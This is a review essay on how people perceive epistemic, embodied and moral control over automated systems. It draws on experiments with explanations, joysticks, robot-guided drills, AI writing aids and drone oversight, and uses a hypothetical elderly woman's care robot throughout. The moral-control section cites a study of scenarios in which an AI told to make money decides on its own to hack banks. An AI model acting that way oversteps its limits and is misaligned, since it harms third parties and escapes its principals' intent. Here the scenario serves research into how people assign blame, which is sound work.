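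Explanations can improve people's understanding of a system without raising their own ratings of how well they understand it. Most of the novices in *Better Together?* (2024) rated their understanding the same before and after a set of explanations, although they said in conversation that it had improved. The researchers suggest that the explanations showed people how much they had been missing, so they learned more but also judged themselves by a higher standard. They cite earlier work in which people given dense explanations of a system's inner workings did better on tests of understanding but felt they understood less.

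Work from 2025 and 2026 is similarly mixed. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise discussed an explanation with a language model. In the group that started from a Shapley explanation, accuracy at choosing the better model rose from 0.48 to 0.60, and felt understanding rose from 3.80 to 5.20. The two gains were about equally large relative to the spread of the answers. A control group that had no conversation improved on neither measure.

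Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, ran a larger experiment in which 628 people had to recommend exercises. Some explanations covered only the AI's choice, while others said why it was better than the choice a person would probably make. The second kind improved people's own skill more. In another version, people chose first and the explanation addressed their actual choice. They learned about as much as the people whose choice was predicted, but felt less competent. The experiment tested skill at the task, not understanding of the AI, but it is evidence that people can feel less competent even when they learn about as much.

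Language models can also turn technical charts into plain text. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that such text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, across seven kinds of chart. People with less experience of explainable AI gained more. The gain in trust appeared to come from greater perceived understanding, which is worrying if that understanding is mistaken. The figures do not show whether it was, because there was no test of what people had learned.

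Sarkar (2024) raises a more basic objection to asking a language model to explain its own output. The explanation can be fluent without reflecting the process that produced the output. Sarkar suggests calling such texts "exoplanations", and they may still help a user think critically about an answer. If Ruth's robot told her why it had withheld a tablet, she could compare that reason with her prescription, but she could not assume that it had influenced the decision.

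### Measuring perceived transparency

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026), offer a questionnaire that covers much of perceived epistemic control. They define technology transparency as users having the information they want about a technology, in particular what it is doing, how it reaches its results, and why. One scale, TechTra-P, measures how transparent a technology seems to people. The other, TechTra-N, measures how transparent they think it should be. Both use the same ten items, which users rate from 1 to 7:

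- how the product works
- why it behaves as it does
- how to use it
- how accurately it works
- what its behaviour is based on
- what personal data it uses
- what it is doing at the moment
- what it will do next
- how it helps users to reach their goals
- how much they can trust it

The items on how the product works, what it is doing and what it will do next closely match three of the four epistemic judgements. No item specifically covers the fourth, checking. The nearest is the item on accuracy, but Ruth could know that the robot picks the right tablet 99 times in 100 and still be unable to tell when it has picked the wrong one.

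Hein and colleagues used an online survey to choose the questionnaire items. The 191 respondents rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They found the washing machine the most transparent and the chatbot the least, but wanted transparency most from the chatbot and least from the washing machine. On average, they rated their knowledge of how to use the technologies at 6.00 and their knowledge of how the technologies work at 4.79. People evidently distinguish the two kinds of knowledge when asked about both together.

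Twenty-three user experience professionals then tried the scales and found them easy to use, though some had trouble telling a few items apart. In the final study, 73 people met Pepper in person, a humanoid robot that guessed their age and identified a plant. Pepper explained to some of them how it had done so. Perceived transparency averaged 4.69 with the explanation and 3.96 without it.

The explanation was false. An operator in the next room controlled the robot and produced each person's "estimated" age by adding a year to the age they had given on a form. Describing a mechanism that did not exist therefore made people feel better informed about the robot. Average ratings were higher on all ten items, which suggests that the explanation improved people's general impression as well as answering particular questions. Hein and colleagues state that the scales measure experience and cannot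 show whether a technology is actually transparent, as their own experiment illustrates.

The statistical evidence supports using each scale as a single score. Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 for perceived transparency in the robot study and 0.79 for the need for transparency, and the analysis suggested one underlying component in each. But Hein and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises the correlations between items without testing how well a proposed model fits them. A model with separate factors for mechanism, prediction and present state might therefore fit better. Either way, a single score would hide the difference between Ruth and her robot's engineer.

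The two scales were not significantly correlated in any of the studies (−0.09, 0.14 and 0.13), so how transparent a machine seems to someone is a poor guide to how transparent they want it to be. If Ruth gives her robot a low score for perceived transparency, she may be frustrated, or she may not want to know more. Needs are also hard to measure, as some of the professionals noted, because users may not be aware of them and asking about a need can influence it. Most participants in the survey and the robot study were young adults, so people of Ruth's age may well have different needs.

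In the robot study, perceived transparency correlated at 0.61 with finding the robot predictable, but at only 0.16 with finding it controllable. The second correlation was not statistically significant, though a sample of 73 is too small to rule out a modest relationship. The result fits the view that people can feel informed about a machine without feeling able to direct it.

### Epistemic control in science

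Scientists who use machine learning also need to know whether they understand their tools, and they have shared standards for judging this. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti restates tracking and tracing as conditions on scientific work. An instrument, method or project meets his tracking condition if it responds to the standards of evidence and method that scientists in the field accept. It meets the tracing condition if at least one scientist can follow, in the field's own terms, how it arrives at its result. For example, a routine laboratory method of copying DNA meets the tracking condition if each step conforms to current benchmarks, and the tracing condition if a biologist can explain how the final product came about.

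A neural network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer can fail the tracking condition much as the wolf classifier did, by relying on non-medical information accidentally left in the images. The tracing condition is at risk when altering a few pixels ruins a network's performance and its users do not understand the processing well enough to anticipate this. Ratti thinks epistemic control does not guarantee success but makes problems like these easier to find.

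Ratti replies to another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, who feared that machine learning pushes humans away from the centre of science. A neural network builds its own internal representations, spreading each feature over many nodes and using each node for many features. Some of these representations may not match any concept that scientists have, or even could have.

Ratti answers that how much this opacity matters depends on what scientists are trying to do. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops needs to match the parts of a model to genes, proteins and processes, which Ratti considers impossible for large models. A biologist who wants to sort tumours into types needs no such match and can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that opacity does not affect many of the choices people make when building a model. For example, they must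 decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, which affects how they measure the model's performance.

The argument about goals is stronger than the argument about scientists' choices, because choosing the data and the measure of error lets scientists influence the model but doesn't tell them whether it relies on a shortcut. But as Ratti acknowledges, tools that predict well and explain poorly can push a field towards prediction, so that biologists who once wanted mechanisms settle for classifications. They would then keep their epistemic control partly by setting less demanding goals, as Ruth would if she decided that she only wanted the robot to be punctual.

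### Does control require knowing the mechanism?

People control many machines whose workings they could not explain. Dennett's definition of control does not require knowing why a machine goes into the state its controller wants. If Ruth presses the red button and the robot reliably stops, learning how its brakes work would probably not give her more control. Ratti cites the statisticians Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who took a similar position on machine learning. They put predicting well ahead of an intelligible picture of the underlying relationships.

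A requirement to know the mechanism might also exclude almost everyone. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. Science still succeeds, he argues, because scientists learn ways to draw on what others understand. Mechanism also mattered least to participants in the Pepper study, who gave the lowest need rating of all ten items to how the robot works (5.26) and the highest to how far they could trust it (6.45).

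The first reason to understand a machine's mechanism is that its good record may not hold in new circumstances. Ruth can learn from a year of punctual deliveries what the robot does in conditions like those of the past year, but not what will happen after a power cut, a change of prescription or a move to a darker flat. If she knew that the robot read labels with a camera, she could expect trouble in dim light before it brought the wrong tablet. The network that relied on stray information in medical images also had a good record, and its users needed to know something about how it worked to see when that record would stop being a reliable guide.

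Both sides are partly right, because "prediction" covers two abilities: forecasting what a machine will do if left alone, and predicting how it will respond to one's own actions. Control depends on the second. Ruth, lying in bed with the remote out of reach, had only the first. The people who saw Shapley explanations in the 2021 experiment also lacked the second, though they thought they knew which changes would alter the outcome.

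People can learn by trial how a machine responds to them, without knowing how it works, as long as trials are easy and low-risk and the future resembles the past. Knowing how it works matters more when circumstances change, when mistakes are serious, or when nobody can check the output. Ruth can manage without this knowledge for tablets that she compares with a packet. She would need it more if the robot mixed her medicines into a drink, because she could no longer check them.

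The user does not have to be the one who knows the mechanism, either. Tracing requires only that someone suitable understands the system, so Ruth may reasonably rely on an engineer, provided she can reach one. But this makes her rating of her own understanding harder to interpret. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gives researchers a reason to ask for more than a rating. They could ask Ruth what the robot would do if she pressed the button while it was handing her a glass of water, and how sure she is, then have her press it.

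## Embodied control: judging that one's actions can steer or stop the machine

When Ruth presses the red button and the robot halts, she experiences the halt as her own doing, without having to work out that she caused it. Psychologists call this experience the sense of agency, and since 2012 they have studied how it changes when a machine takes over part of a task.

Their experiments supply much of the evidence on perceived embodied control. It differs from the sense of agency, which accompanies something a person is doing or has just done, because it is a judgement about what they could do. Ruth can therefore have it while the robot stands idle, because there is a button she could press, even though she last pressed it in the spring.

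### How the sense of agency arises

Psychologists distinguish a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, the feeling is a low-level experience that may never reach consciousness, while the judgement comes from higher-level thinking, possibly about causes. The paper gives the example of Peter, a soldier in a firing squad where one rifle holds a blank. Peter may doubt that his bullet hit the prisoner, or that he fired a bullet at all, but he probably knows whether he pulled the trigger. Similarly, Ruth can be certain that she pushed the stick on the remote but not that this made the robot turn.

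The best-known explanation of the feeling is the comparator model, which Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) use to interpret their experiments in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. When Ruth pushes the stick left, her brain uses an internal model of how the remote works, built through practice, to predict what will follow. It then compares the prediction with what she sees. If the robot turns left as predicted, she feels that she turned it, but if it turns right, the feeling is weaker.

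On this model, a match between prediction and outcome is enough to produce the feeling, whatever the real cause. If the robot was about to turn left anyway, Ruth's prediction comes true and she feels that she turned it, as she does each morning with the dead microphone.

Cue-integration theory holds that people combine this comparison with other information, such as how well the task is going and what they know about the automation, and give most weight to whichever source seems most reliable. A postdictive account holds that people infer their agency during or after the event, from what they remember intending and what they saw happen. Ueda and colleagues accept that their results fit a comparison made afterwards about as well as one made at the time.

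The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate it. But as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out, they may pick up what the experimenter hopes to hear. Having to reflect on an experience may also change it.

### Intentional binding

For these reasons many researchers prefer an indirect measure. *Beyond the “urge to move”* explains the usual procedure. Participants watch a clock with a fast-moving hand. In some trials they only press a button, and in others they only hear a tone. Each time, they report where the hand was when the press or tone occurred. Then, in further trials, the button press produces the tone after a short delay, and they report where the hand was at either the press or the tone.

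In this last arrangement, people tend to judge that the press happened later, and the tone earlier, than when each occurs alone. If someone places the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the perceived interval between them shrinks by 60 milliseconds. In other experiments, people estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock.

Researchers named the effect intentional binding because it seemed to depend on acting intentionally. It did not appear in early experiments when magnetic stimulation of the brain made a participant's finger move involuntarily. If only intended actions bind to their effects, researchers could use the shortened interval to detect a sense of agency without asking participants about it. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* adds that such measures usually concern the low-level feeling of agency rather than the considered judgement.

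This use of binding is now disputed. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the experiments on involuntary movements had methodological flaws, that later experiments found comparable binding without any intended action, and that any effect of intention was small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* reports that a growing body of research attributes binding to causation rather than intention. If so, when the robot knocks a glass off the table, Ruth might perceive the knock and the crash as closer together in time than they were, though she had no part in either.

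A separate objection to the comparator model comes from the experiments in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, which suggest that binding does not come from predicting the sensory result of a movement. Being able to use a voluntary action to determine when something happens may be enough. The paper leaves open whether binding contributes to the sense of agency in another way, by making actions and their effects seem closer together.

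Binding can therefore show how closely in time people connect two events, but it cannot by itself show whether they felt that they caused the second event or only perceived that something did. It also requires an action followed by an effect, so it could not measure Ruth's confidence in a button she is not pressing.

### Aircraft and joysticks

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured the sense of agency with both binding and ratings in a simulated flight. They knew of no earlier study of it in such an applied setting. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, a new heading had to be chosen, set with a scroll wheel and engaged with a button. Participants did all three in the least automated condition. Automation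 took over the choice in the second condition, the choice and the setting in the third, and all three steps in the fourth. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the estimates grew longer, which the researchers read as weaker binding, and the ratings fell. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within individual participants.

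That figure is less impressive than it looks. Each correlation rests on four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Automation also had no significant effect at the shortest delay. In the fully automatic condition, participants did not press anything, so they timed the interval from a green light instead of from their own action.

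The other three conditions are easier to compare because they all ended with the participant pressing the same button. The estimates still rose from one to the next, so what participants did before pressing it seems to have mattered. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency. The ratings, which do not depend on binding, changed in the same direction. This counts against the objection that people with less to do paid a different kind of attention to the delay. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result more cautiously, as showing that automation also weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. That interpretation would hold even if binding turned out to reflect causation rather than agency.

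Ueda and colleagues found a very different pattern when they varied automation in a continuous task. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. A program reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage. At 90% automation, for example, a steering error of ten centimetres would appear as one centimetre. At full automation, the cursor followed the target however the participant moved the joystick. Nobody told the participants about the program. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the cursor and how well they had done.

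People felt more in control with 33% automation than when they steered unaided. Their ratings of control at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% automation did not differ significantly from their ratings for unaided steering. At 95% and at full automation, they felt less in control than when they steered unaided, although they rated their performance far higher. When the program instead enlarged their errors by 66%, they felt less in control.

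The comparator model explains the fall in ratings at high automation. At that level, the visible cursor was often far from where people's own movements would have put it, and in a later analysis of the data, larger gaps went with lower ratings. Cue integration would explain why the ratings did not fall sooner. With little automation, people could not easily tell the program's contribution from their own, so they judged by the good result.

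These ratings did not measure actual control. By Dennett's definition, participants controlled the cursor only if they could put it wherever they wanted. At 90% automation, someone who wanted it at the left edge of the screen would have moved it only a tenth of the way there from the target. Participants had no reason to discover this, since they were told to follow the target and the program helped them do so. Their ignorance of the program probably doesn't fully explain the ratings. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even though they knew about it.

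Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the sense of agency while automation improves performance. They hope this will help keep operators involved and able to take over when the equipment fails. Their experiment provides some support for the first claim, but they did not test whether people who felt in control were better at taking over. A design that preserves the feeling of control but removes 90% of the operator's influence could equally leave operators unprepared. The researchers acknowledge that the 90% figure may not apply elsewhere. They suggest it could be higher for a tanker, which responds so slowly that its crew cannot easily tell what their own actions have done.

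The two experiments are compatible because they automated different things. In the simulated flight, the machine took over whole steps, and participants could see that it had. With the joystick, people kept the goal and kept moving throughout, while the program corrected the result. Participants were also asked different questions, and someone may feel that a cursor is under their control without claiming to have caused all of its movement.

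### A drill shared with a robot

In both of those experiments, people could see what the automation did but could not feel it. *Beyond Task Performance* tested a machine whose force people could feel. Participants held a cordless drill attached to a robot arm and drilled rows of holes for a coat rack, with four levels of support from the arm. The arm never moved on its own, but as the drill approached the board, it turned the drill towards the correct angle and drew it towards the nearest correct position, much as a magnet would. The researchers could analyse data from 26 of the 28 participants, nearly all of them men in their twenties.

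Participants answered three questions about their sense of agency and three about embodiment, the feeling that the machine belonged to their body, all on a seven-point scale. The questions included whether they could move the machine exactly as they wished, as if it obeyed their will (agency), and whether they could feel its movements (embodiment). The researchers also measured flow, the absorption people feel in a task that suits their skill.

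| Guidance from the robot | Weight the robot carried | Sense of agency | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 kg | 3.99 | 4.25 |
| Light | 2.5 kg | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Medium | 2.5 kg | 4.69 | 5.06 |
| Firm | 2.5 kg | 3.26 | 4.40 |

The researchers describe this as an inverted U, in which moderate automation gives people a stronger sense of agency than either extreme. The left side of the U, where agency rises from no guidance to light guidance, is doubtful. Without guidance, participants had to carry most of the drill's weight and move the robot arm themselves. With light guidance, the robot carried all of the weight, so participants may have felt more in control because the tool was lighter, not because the robot was guiding it. The researchers also note that the condition without guidance was not ordinary drilling, because the robot arm was still attached.

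The right side is more convincing, since the weight stayed the same while the guidance grew firmer. Agency was significantly lower with firm guidance than with light or medium guidance, even though greater support made the drilling more accurate. In the joystick experiment, by contrast, a good deal of correction did not reduce people's sense of control. The results differ probably because a person holding the drill feels the arm resist whenever they depart from the correct line, while the joystick gave no such sign that something else was steering.

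Feeling able to move the machine and feeling it as part of the body were related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two scores. The average embodiment score was 2.63 without guidance, 3.55 with light guidance and 3.62 with medium guidance. It stayed below the middle of the scale even when people felt well able to move the drill, so perceived embodied control evidently does not require a machine to feel like part of the body.

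The researchers also propose grip force as a way of tracking the sense of agency without interrupting people. But the correlation was only 0.20, and it appeared only when they ranked each person's grip across the four conditions. Ruth's physician would learn very little from a sensor in her remote about how far she felt in control.

### What "embodied" can mean for software

People operate a writing program with their hands or voice, and they can judge how far these actions determine its output. They can do this even though they don't move the program around a room and it would be odd to ask whether it feels like part of their body.

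Physical actions reveal less about a person's control when writing with AI than when using a drill. Writing a sentence takes many keystrokes and accepting a suggested one takes a single press, but approving a finished email and dismissing it may take the same movement. These actions differ in how much of the result the person selected. Experiments on writing with AI therefore measure whether people felt that they had written the text and controlled what it contained.

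Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested a program that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions and drafts a reply from the answers. Twelve Japanese adults replied to six emails with the program, to six by writing their own instructions for the AI, and to six without AI. After each set, they rated on seven-point scales how much they felt they had written the replies and how much they had controlled the content.

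Participants rated both their agency and their control lower with the question-based program than with either of the other methods, and they largely agreed. Kendall's W, which would be 1 if everyone had ranked the three methods in the same order, was 0.95 for agency and 0.89 for control. Yet they worked faster with the program, found the work less demanding and were more satisfied with the results.

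They could still determine what they sent, by adding their own answers, asking for another draft or rewriting every word before replying. But they had given up most of the composing, and apparently this was enough to make them feel less in control of the content. One participant in a later five-day trial described a shift "from that of an author to that of an editor". Of the eight participants in that trial whose experiences were analysed, three reported less agency and control. The other five noticed no change, and gave reasons such as checking the drafts carefully or replacing words they would not normally use. Correcting drafts may therefore help people feel that they have the power to do so, though eight interviews cannot establish this.

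Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared two kinds of AI support in a more personal task. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. When some participants had not typed for 20 seconds, the AI asked them a question, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and left the writing to them. Others saw suggestions for their next few words after pausing for about a second, and could press Tab to accept them, press Esc to dismiss them or keep typing.

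The kind of support made no significant difference to ratings of control, either on a seven-question scale or on a slider from "Me" to "AI". People who wrote letters felt more in control than those who wrote reflections. On another slider, about whom the text should belong to, people who received questions attributed more of it to themselves than people who received suggested words.

Among participants who received suggested words, those who accepted more of them felt less in control (a correlation of −0.29). Accepting suggestions may have lowered their sense of control, or people who already felt less in control of the writing may have relied on the AI more.

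The email and gratitude experiments do not establish that AI reduces felt control over emails but leaves it intact in personal writing. Bui and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so both groups could have felt less in control than people writing alone. Each participant in the email experiment also tried all three methods, which makes differences between the methods easy to notice and perhaps to exaggerate, while each participant in the gratitude experiment saw only one kind of support and had nothing to compare it with.

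The AI also did much less of the gratitude writing. Of the suggestions that people either accepted or rejected, they accepted an average of only 12% in letters and 18% in reflections. Some people who were supposed to receive questions said that they barely used them or that the assistant never appeared. About one in five people in each group said unprompted that the help was optional or left them in control. People mostly ignored both kinds of support, so the two were unlikely to produce very different feelings of control.

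The questions about control also differed. Miura and colleagues asked about control over the content of the replies. Bui and colleagues used a scale that averages answers about controlling one's writing, being free to organise one's ideas, being responsible for the text, and whether the AI acted as a ghostwriter or as a controllable tool. The average could hide a change in one of these.

Finally, an AI asked people questions in both experiments. In the email program, the AI used the answers as instructions for a draft it wrote, while in the gratitude task people wrote the answers into their own text. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ so much, but it suggests that being questioned by a machine need not reduce felt control, and that who writes the text afterwards may matter more.

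### Steering, correcting, vetoing and stopping

As machines take over routine work, people increasingly watch and step in when necessary. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes this change in aircraft and factories. How much control people think they have depends on whether stepping in would mean steering what the machine does, correcting something it has done or produced, vetoing an action before it takes effect, or stopping one that is under way.

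| Intervention | Ruth and her robot | Nearest case in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Driving it to the window with the remote | Moving the joystick or the drill |
| Correcting | Sending it back because it brought the wrong tablet | Rewriting an email draft |
| Vetoing | Refusing a trip to the kitchen that it has announced | Not engaging a heading, or dismissing suggested words |
| Stopping | Pressing the red button as it rolls towards her foot | None |

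Ruth could reasonably have different levels of confidence in her ability to steer the robot, stop it and correct its mistakes. Steering takes a steady hand for as long as the robot is moving, and she may doubt she has one in the evening. Pushing a large button once to stop it is easier, but she has to do it in time, and stopping the robot in a doorway may leave her unable to get out. She can correct a mistake only if she notices it while she can still undo it, so she would have to send back a wrong tablet before swallowing it.

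How easily a person can veto a machine's action depends on whether the machine waits for approval. If the robot asks permission and does nothing until Ruth agrees, she can veto a trip by staying silent. If it announces the trip and leaves after five seconds, she has to hear the announcement, understand it and respond in that time. Ruth would probably give the same answer in both cases if asked whether she can refuse, but she has much less actual control in the second.

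The simulated flight shows how a measure of agency can miss the power to veto. In three of the four conditions, the aircraft changed course only after the participant pressed the button, so participants had the same formal power to withhold a manoeuvre in all three. Yet as automation took over the earlier steps, they felt less and less that they had caused the change of course. They were right, since someone who approves another's plan contributes less to it than someone who makes it. But a designer who took the falling ratings as a loss of every kind of control would have overlooked the power to veto. That power may have had little practical value, because participants had to avoid the other aircraft and had little reason to refuse a heading that would do so.

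None of these experiments tested stopping. When people let the joystick rest for more than a second, the cursor disappeared. When they let go of the drill in the guided conditions, it floated, and the arm never moved by itself, so there was nothing to halt. This is a serious gap because stopping is often the only intervention left when a moving machine does something unexpected. People may also hold strong opinions about their ability to stop a machine without ever having used it. George and colleagues gave their drivers the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control", so we cannot tell from the responses whether a driver was thinking of the steering wheel or the brake.

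Researchers could ask about each intervention separately and describe the circumstances, for example by asking Ruth whether she could halt the robot before it reached the door. If she rated her ability to stop it at seven and her ability to steer it at one, an average of four would obscure that she can prevent the robot from running over her foot but cannot get it to bring her a glass of water.

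## Moral control: judging that one can govern and answer for the machine

Ruth does not want the robot to tell visitors which medicines she takes. Her perceived moral control depends on whether she thinks she could stop it, that the decision is hers, and that she would have to answer for it if the robot told a neighbour about her sleeping pills. These are judgements about ability, authority and responsibility. The three often go together, because organisations tend to give authority to people who can use it and then hold them responsible, but with intelligent machines a person can easily have one without the others.

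### Ability, authority and responsibility

A visiting nurse may know the service code that switches off the robot's dose limits, which gives her the ability to change the doses, but only the physician has the authority to do so. Ruth has the authority to decide who hears about her medicines, but she lacks the ability if the robot has no privacy setting. The local manager of the rental company may have to answer to Ruth's family for an accident, even though head office forbids her to alter the robot and never taught her how.

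"Authority" can mean permission or power over other people. Control does not require permission, since a burglar who picked up the remote would control the robot about as well as Ruth does. But power over other people can be a means of control. A hospital board cannot rewrite the program that sorts its patients, but it can order the IT staff to do so. Someone who says she has no authority over a machine may mean that she is not allowed to change it, or that nobody would listen if she asked.

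*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a role but not the authority to influence the processes behind the outcome. This can happen because the design limits the person's actions, or because the automation or its surroundings are so unpredictable that even an operator with full permission and working controls has little effect on what happens.

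Researchers do not always use "moral control" to mean all three judgements. Van den Bosch and colleagues, for example, use it to mean only the ability.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can justly be blamed. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator can know in advance what it will do, so one of them can fairly answer for it. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour in ways neither can predict, so Matthias concluded that neither has enough control over it to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

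*In the loop, out of sync* (Reimann and Kneer, 2026) points out that even the firmest believers in the responsibility gap think it depends on context and that meaningful human control can prevent it. The gap may also be partial. Veluwenkamp describes responsibility as diminishing, but not disappearing, when people give up control to autonomous systems.

Critics reply that ordinary standards already deal with people who cause harm they did not foresee. Reimann and Kneer cite Köhler and colleagues, who argue that negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. People are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Suppose the robot gives Ruth the wrong tablet in a dark kitchen. Even without foreseeing this particular mistake, the manufacturer was reckless if it knew that the camera was unreliable in dim light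 and sold the robot anyway, and negligent if it never tested the camera in dim light.

This objection uses Matthias's premise against his conclusion. If manufacturers know that a learning machine will do things they cannot predict, they choose to take a risk when they release it without safeguards. But some such risks are justified. The manufacturer may have tested the robot thoroughly and found that it made fewer mistakes than nurses do, and the robot may still learn a harmful habit that no reasonable test would have revealed. In that case nobody was reckless or negligent. A defender of responsibility gaps would say that the robot's mistake wronged Ruth and nobody is to blame, while a critic could say that she had bad luck, like a patient who suffers a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. The objection therefore leaves far fewer responsibility gaps, but it doesn't show that there are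 none.

Deserving blame is only one way of being responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. Roughly, accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others, and active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. The rental manager may be blameless for an accident but still owe the family an explanation she cannot give. If a questionnaire asks her only whether she is "responsible" for the robot, she could reasonably answer either yes or no.

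Philosophers have since proposed several related gaps. One, listed in FAU's *Beyond Responsibility* (2026), is John Danaher's retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves punishment. This could lead them to punish someone merely for being near the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

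A means of control may be enough to put someone in this position even if they can't use it. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report four experiments on machines that let a human take over. Observers held the human more responsible for the AI's mistakes if a manual mode existed, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. People still preferred to have a manual mode. Ruth's red button may therefore reassure her but also make her neighbours more likely to blame her for an accident that happened too fast for her to press it.

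TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment on partly automated cars. Participants put most of the blame for crashes on the driver, although they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid them. The observers in the earlier experiments might have overlooked the lack of time, but a similar oversight does not explain this result. The researchers call this way of assigning blame a "culpability gap", meaning that people distribute blame unreasonably, not that nobody deserves it.

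People can also blame a machine less when it shares control with a human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports an average blame rating of 75.56 for a fully autonomous car. The machine's rating fell to 59.50 or 48.51 when it shared control with a human, depending on which of them was the main driver. People even put some blame on the human in a fully autonomous car, who had no part in the decision. But when the human and the machine shared control and one of them made a harmful intervention, participants blamed humans and machines about equally for it (53.36 and 49.78).

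*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also suggests that people do not automatically blame the human. In some scenarios, either the human or the AI told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack banks. Participants attributed more causality, blame and foreseeability to whichever party did the hacking. A party's closeness to the harmful act may therefore matter more than whether it is human. The driver of a partly automated car is at risk of blame because she is at the scene and appears able to intervene.

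Some of this blame may be fair. A driver who knows that her attention will lapse and still relies on the automation resembles a drunk driver, who is responsible because of an earlier choice. The comparison is much weaker for an employee whose manager assigns her to watch a machine, or for a driver who believed an advertisement that the car didn't need watching.

### Do overseers feel responsible?

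Participants in these experiments were mostly observers judging someone else. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) instead questioned people who had done the overseeing themselves. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274, who monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled that a critical situation, such as bad weather, had arisen and that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

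An AI system appeared to grey out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one of the actions available. The system was a simulation that kept the correct action available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that each participant would experience at least one. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements about the crash on a seven-point scale.

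| Judgement | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." | Lower with one action (H = 98.87) |
| Causation | "I caused the drone to crash." Two more statements, that the participant could have avoided the crash and could have prevented it | Lower with one action (H = 58.58) |
| Foreseeability and understanding | "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone." "I understand why the drone crashed." | Lower with one action (H = 18.56) |
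| Control | "I felt like I was in control over the crash of the drone." | Not reported |

The same four groups answered every question, so a larger value of the test statistic H means a larger difference between the groups. Restricting people to one action therefore affected their sense of responsibility most and their sense of having foreseen and understood the crash least. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people who had two, four or six actions. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as overseers keep a meaningful choice.

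The paper gives no result for the control statement, but its causation score partly measures perceived control, because two of the three causation statements are about whether the participant could have avoided or prevented the crash. These two may be better measures of it than the control statement, since "in control over the crash" is an odd way to describe an event that nobody wanted.

The claim that people need a meaningful choice to feel responsible is harder to accept. In the tenth and last situation, participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than participants with one. If they were thinking of that crash, having several useless options made them feel more responsible for it, much as choosing a lottery ticket made Langer's office workers value it more. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", and this situation was arguably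 an example. An organisation that wanted its overseers to accept blame could exploit this effect by giving them an extra option that did nothing.

But participants may have been thinking of an earlier crash. People with two or more actions chose less accurately in the first nine situations than people with one, so they probably crashed more drones through their own mistakes. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. The results could therefore reflect people's mistakes rather than their number of options. Asking only about the tenth situation, and comparing people who had made the same number of mistakes before it, would help separate the two explanations.

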